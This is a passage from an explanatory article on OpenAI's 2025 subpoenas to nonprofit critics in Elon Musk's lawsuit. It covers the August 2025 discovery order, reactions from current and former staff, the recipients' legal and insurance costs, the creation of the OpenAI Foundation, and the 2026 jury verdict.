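Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation", and few of his critics disputed that companies routinely subpoena outsiders. Recipients also commonly try to narrow broad requests. When OpenAI subpoenaed Meta, Amelia Martella of Fordham University's Corporate Law Center expected Meta to do so, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*.

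The disagreement is over whether OpenAI should have made such broad demands of small nonprofits. Grimmelmann said that OpenAI's approach might suit a lawsuit between very large companies but was "really oppressive" here. The recipients would have to search their records extensively or pay lawyers to fight the subpoenas, and he suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover their legal fees. Page thought that the subpoenas were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and that either way they acted as a tax on criticism because "attorneys are expensive".

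Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving like this. But he considered it plausible that OpenAI had hired very aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. This would explain why the requests were so broad even if OpenAI's leaders had no plan to harass critics. It explains Kwon's response less well, because he defended the requests when he could have said that the lawyers had gone too far.

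OpenAI's treatment of Meta helps test Kwon's claim that lawyers narrow these requests through negotiation. OpenAI served its subpoena on Meta on 18 June 2025, and Meta objected on 2 July. Quartz reported that the two companies then discussed the objections four times before OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to produce the documents. But neither Kwon nor Calvin described any offer to narrow the requests sent to Encode. If the broad wording was only an opening position, there is no public sign that OpenAI later narrowed it.

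### The August 2025 order

OpenAI had much better grounds for its questions to Meta. On 3 February 2025, a week before the bid, Musk texted Zuckerberg to ask whether he would join him and several others in "bidding on the OpenAI IP". Zuckerberg suggested they talk about it instead of texting. These messages became public in March 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*), but OpenAI had already told the court in August 2025 that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent.

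The court had at first been receptive, and on 9 July it allowed discovery about the bid because the bid might contradict Musk's arguments in the first phase of the case. Musk was objecting to OpenAI's conversion into a business, yet he had tried to buy its assets with a group of private investors.

Meta replied that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk, and that Meta's internal messages were irrelevant. On 26 August Musk's lawyers also asked the judge to block the request. They said he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" had no bearing on the current phase. OpenAI answered that its requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years". According to OpenAI, Musk's side had said there were few documents because most of the discussions were oral, which made it more important to question the people involved.

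Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on 29 August that a magistrate judge had blocked further discovery into Musk's bid. OpenAI would have to wait for evidence about the offer and any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg.

The criticism that Calvin and Field cite almost certainly comes from this order. Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. Field quoted a judge who, in August, reversed an earlier decision to allow discovery about Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI, after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". The month, the subject and the reversal match the order Koenig described.

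The criticism supports the recipients' general complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much. But the reported ruling concerned the bid and Meta, and there is no indication that it decided whether the subpoenas to Encode or any other nonprofit were valid. It may still have weakened OpenAI's position on request 9, about the bid, and on its questions about Meta and Zuckerberg, since the judge had postponed discovery on those subjects. Some commentators interpreted the criticism too broadly. Thezvi, for example, cited it as though the judge had admonished OpenAI for its demands on Encode.

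No court is known to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas. To get a ruling against Encode after it objected, OpenAI would have had to file a motion to compel, as it effectively did against Meta. Neither Kwon nor Calvin mentioned such a motion, and press coverage of the dispute does not report one against any of the nonprofits.

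## Reactions, costs and what followed

The pressure on OpenAI came mostly from public criticism and not from the courts. Some of it came from OpenAI's own staff.

### Joshua Achiam's statement

Joshua Achiam led OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company had created in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He responded to Calvin's thread on X the day it appeared, saying the views were his own. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He did not give his opinions on SB 53, but he commended Calvin for speaking up.

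Achiam agreed with Kwon that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but objected to how OpenAI was fighting back. He argued that OpenAI could fight Musk using the large amount of public information about him, and could work productively on bills like SB 53, where it had expertise and a legitimate interest. He said it should not do things that make it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". OpenAI says it has a duty to all of humanity, and Achiam thought this duty set a very high bar for its conduct.

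Achiam cited a 2024 dispute as a precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had exposed agreements that barred departing employees from criticising the company, backed by threats to their equity. Achiam called this OpenAI's most significant crisis to date and Kokotajlo's conduct "genuinely heroic". He was reassured that people at the company understood the mistake and corrected it. He concluded that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to "put the little guy in our crosshairs".

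Achiam wrote that power goes wrong through "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback". On this view, OpenAI had a problem whether or not anyone there meant to intimidate Encode. Lee's suggestion that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not watched them closely fits this view.

Johnston drew the opposite lesson from the same dispute. He wrote that OpenAI had once used similar tactics to try to silence its own employees and had now moved on to charities. The facts partly support both views, since OpenAI backed down over the agreements, but only after Kokotajlo went public.

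It is unclear how much Achiam was risking. Kwon said OpenAI's staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation, and noted that it had let them sign a petition for SB 1047. But that freedom may not extend to criticising how the company behaved in a lawsuit, as Achiam did. Thezvi thought the risk was real but did not blame OpenAI, because an employer can reasonably expect staff not to air its problems in public.

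Field reported criticism from current as well as former staff. Achiam is the only serving employee whose criticism Goldman and thezvi quote.

In early 2026, OpenAI moved the mission alignment team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By August he had left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which also listed the heads of safety systems and ethics among the departures. The timing alone does not show that his criticism was connected to either change.

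### Former insiders and dissenters

Helen Toner, who resigned from OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023, wrote that current employees sometimes ask her what she thinks of the company. She praised some of its safety work, including its research on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. But she said "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work" were not great at all. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas. If he was right, the silence of most staff before October is weak evidence of whether they approved.

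Toner and Adler were already known as critics of OpenAI. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom thezvi describes as "no friend to AI safety advocates", had less reason to side with Encode. Howard told Kwon that the published requests did not support Kwon's account. He also thought Kwon's apparent surprise that Calvin had found the episode stressful showed a lack of empathy.

A few people thought the criticism went too far, or welcomed some of what OpenAI had done. When Lee wrote that OpenAI was using "scorched-earth legal tactics" against nonprofits, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the phrase "extremely hyperbolic". He objected to the wording but did not defend the requests. He had a point, because OpenAI apparently let the matter drop when Encode refused to produce anything, and a company using such tactics would probably have gone to court.

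Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thought OpenAI had overreached but thanked it for "using courts like a civilized institution". He reasoned that a company that investigates its opponents through the courts exposes itself to legal criticism, which it could avoid by gathering information in other ways. The subpoenas did expose OpenAI to criticism in one sense, because the public could read and judge its requests, but only if a recipient was willing to publicise them.

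The economist Samuel Hammond was more worried about future lawsuits. He argued that AI companies will soon have exclusive access to AI agents that can carry out long legal projects, and that lawsuits could become a contest over who has more computing power. He wanted OpenAI to show restraint before then.

### OpenAI's response to the criticism

Kwon did not apologise or withdraw any of the requests. He defended the subpoenas in two rounds of posts and wrote of Encode's refusal: "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Encode no longer had to worry about the requests, but only because the court's period for discovery had ended.

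After Kwon's second round, Johnston replied that The Midas Project, which Kwon had called "suddenly newly formed", was 19 months old. In a reply quoted in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, he added that his group had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

Johnston's figure implies that the group was founded around March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was roughly right about the date. But OpenAI did not announce the restructuring until about nine months later, so it is unlikely that anyone set the group up to fight that plan.

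Thezvi contrasted Kwon's posts with the way OpenAI had handled the non-disparagement agreements, and concluded that OpenAI would probably treat subpoenas like these as normal from then on. He wrote that he would have been about half as concerned if Altman had promptly apologised and taken steps to prevent a repeat. One reader asked why, saying that Altman apologises after every scandal and nothing changes inside the company. It is fair to doubt that an apology alone would change OpenAI's conduct, but by apologising, Altman would still have told other nonprofits that OpenAI considered such demands unacceptable, whereas Kwon had told them that it considered them acceptable.

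### Legal costs and insurance

The most certain cost to the recipients was legal work. Encode at least had its own general counsel, though he was a recipient too.

Neither Calvin nor Johnston said in his thread how much the subpoenas cost in legal fees, but a bill of $7,500 would have been more than a tenth of The Midas Project's income from the year before.

The subpoenas also put strain on the people involved. Calvin called it "the most stressful period of my professional life" and attributed the stress to both OpenAI's size and what it was asking for. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Goldman it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you".

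Johnston said that after receiving the subpoenas, he tried to buy legal insurance for The Midas Project and every insurer he approached turned him down. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said, "and that's another way of constraining speech." At least one insurer said it was concerned about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, according to Field.

This is the most concrete harm any recipient has described, though Johnston's account is the only evidence for it. The other insurers' reasons are less clear. A tiny organisation that publishes investigations of very rich companies might have struggled to get cover anyway. Landymore also reports that Johnston attributed the refusals to news coverage of the dispute, so publicity may have contributed, though there would have been no such coverage without the subpoenas.

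A watchdog without insurance would have to pay for its own defence if a company sued it over something it had published. It might therefore leave out accusations it believed but that would be expensive to defend. Johnston suggested that making a group uninsurable could be a strategy for limiting its speech, but of his own group he said only that "maybe that's what's happened to us". He gave no evidence that OpenAI had intended or foreseen this effect.

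### Whether the critics went quiet

Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to "intimidate critics into silence". If that was the aim, it failed with the best-known recipients. Encode kept working on SB 53 until Newsom signed it, and Calvin then made the subpoena public. Johnston wrote that the pressure "didn't work", though he thought it might have worked if he had been less experienced or more easily intimidated.

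The subpoenas became another campaign issue for some of the nonprofits. Johnston discussed them in interviews, including in *Why OpenAI is trying to silence its critics*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, which had also been subpoenaed. The San Francisco Foundation posted NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) on its website.

Several recipients kept criticising OpenAI publicly, but the subpoenas may have deterred other people who had little reason to say so. A former employee might have decided not to talk to The Midas Project after learning that OpenAI had demanded the group's records. A donor might have given to a less controversial cause, or a small charity might have decided not to join a campaign. There is no way to tell from the public record how many people were deterred.

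Advocates said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) that the subpoenas could undermine their credibility by insinuating that they had ties to Musk. An official who believed the insinuation might discount a group's arguments even if the group kept making them.

### The restructuring and the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025, less than three weeks after Calvin's thread. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it with oversight conditions, while acknowledging concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and received 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, while Microsoft received 27 percent.

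The OpenAI Foundation's assets were worth about $130 billion by January 2026, which made it the largest nonprofit in the United States. Most of that was its stake in OpenAI. Bell, of the San Francisco Foundation, said the two were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". Their boards overlapped almost completely.

She compared the arrangement with the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers into businesses in the 1990s. The state required those insurers to preserve their charitable assets permanently, and the deals created foundations with boards separate from the companies. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, saw the close tie as an advantage, because the foundation's stake would grow in value as the company succeeded.

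The subpoenas added to these worries because the foundation could also become a major funder of the nonprofits scrutinising it. Charities already hesitate to criticise potential funders, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out, and OpenAI had also sent some charities legal demands.

OpenAI had appointed Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, to the commission that advised it on its charitable work. He called the subpoenas "distressing" and was troubled by what they signalled to other nonprofits. He attributed them to the "hyper competitive culture" of the AI industry.

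The foundation's first grants are more reassuring. It gave $450,000 to PICO California, a network of community and faith groups that belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that had campaigned over the restructuring. The grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities. PICO said it would stay in the coalition, which was planning to step up its advocacy. So the foundation did not exclude every critic, although PICO is only one of more than 200 recipients in that round and was not among the groups known to have received a subpoena.

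### The trial

Musk's lawsuit continued after the restructuring it was meant to stop. On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss his claims that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and committed fraud, and sent the case to a jury. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the suit "baseless" and part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment". The judge had found the evidence on the charitable trust unclear but strong enough for a trial. That finding weakens Kwon's suggestion that a safety group needed a hidden reason to support Musk on the restructuring.

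OpenAI had asked Encode about Musk's bid in request 9, and at the trial the bid came up during Musk's own cross-examination. On 30 April, his lawyers failed to object to a document. According to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026), this inadvertently opened the door to wide-ranging evidence about the offer, and the trial paused. Musk, who made the bid, was always a more promising source of information about it than Encode, a nonprofit with three employees.

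On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, so the decision was formally the judge's, and she adopted its finding at once. Musk called the outcome a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because whether he had missed the deadline was a question of fact, and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

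Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust or whether Encode had been right about the public interest. It also did not resolve OpenAI's counterclaims, which concern Musk's conduct.

OpenAI has continued to accuse Musk in public. On a web page called *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, it cites reports of a smear campaign led by Musk "and his intermediaries", and says there is evidence that he coordinated with Zuckerberg. OpenAI does not name the intermediaries in that passage. The verdict did not depend on whether Musk had paid or directed any of the subpoenaed nonprofits, so it neither confirmed OpenAI's suspicion nor cleared the nonprofits.
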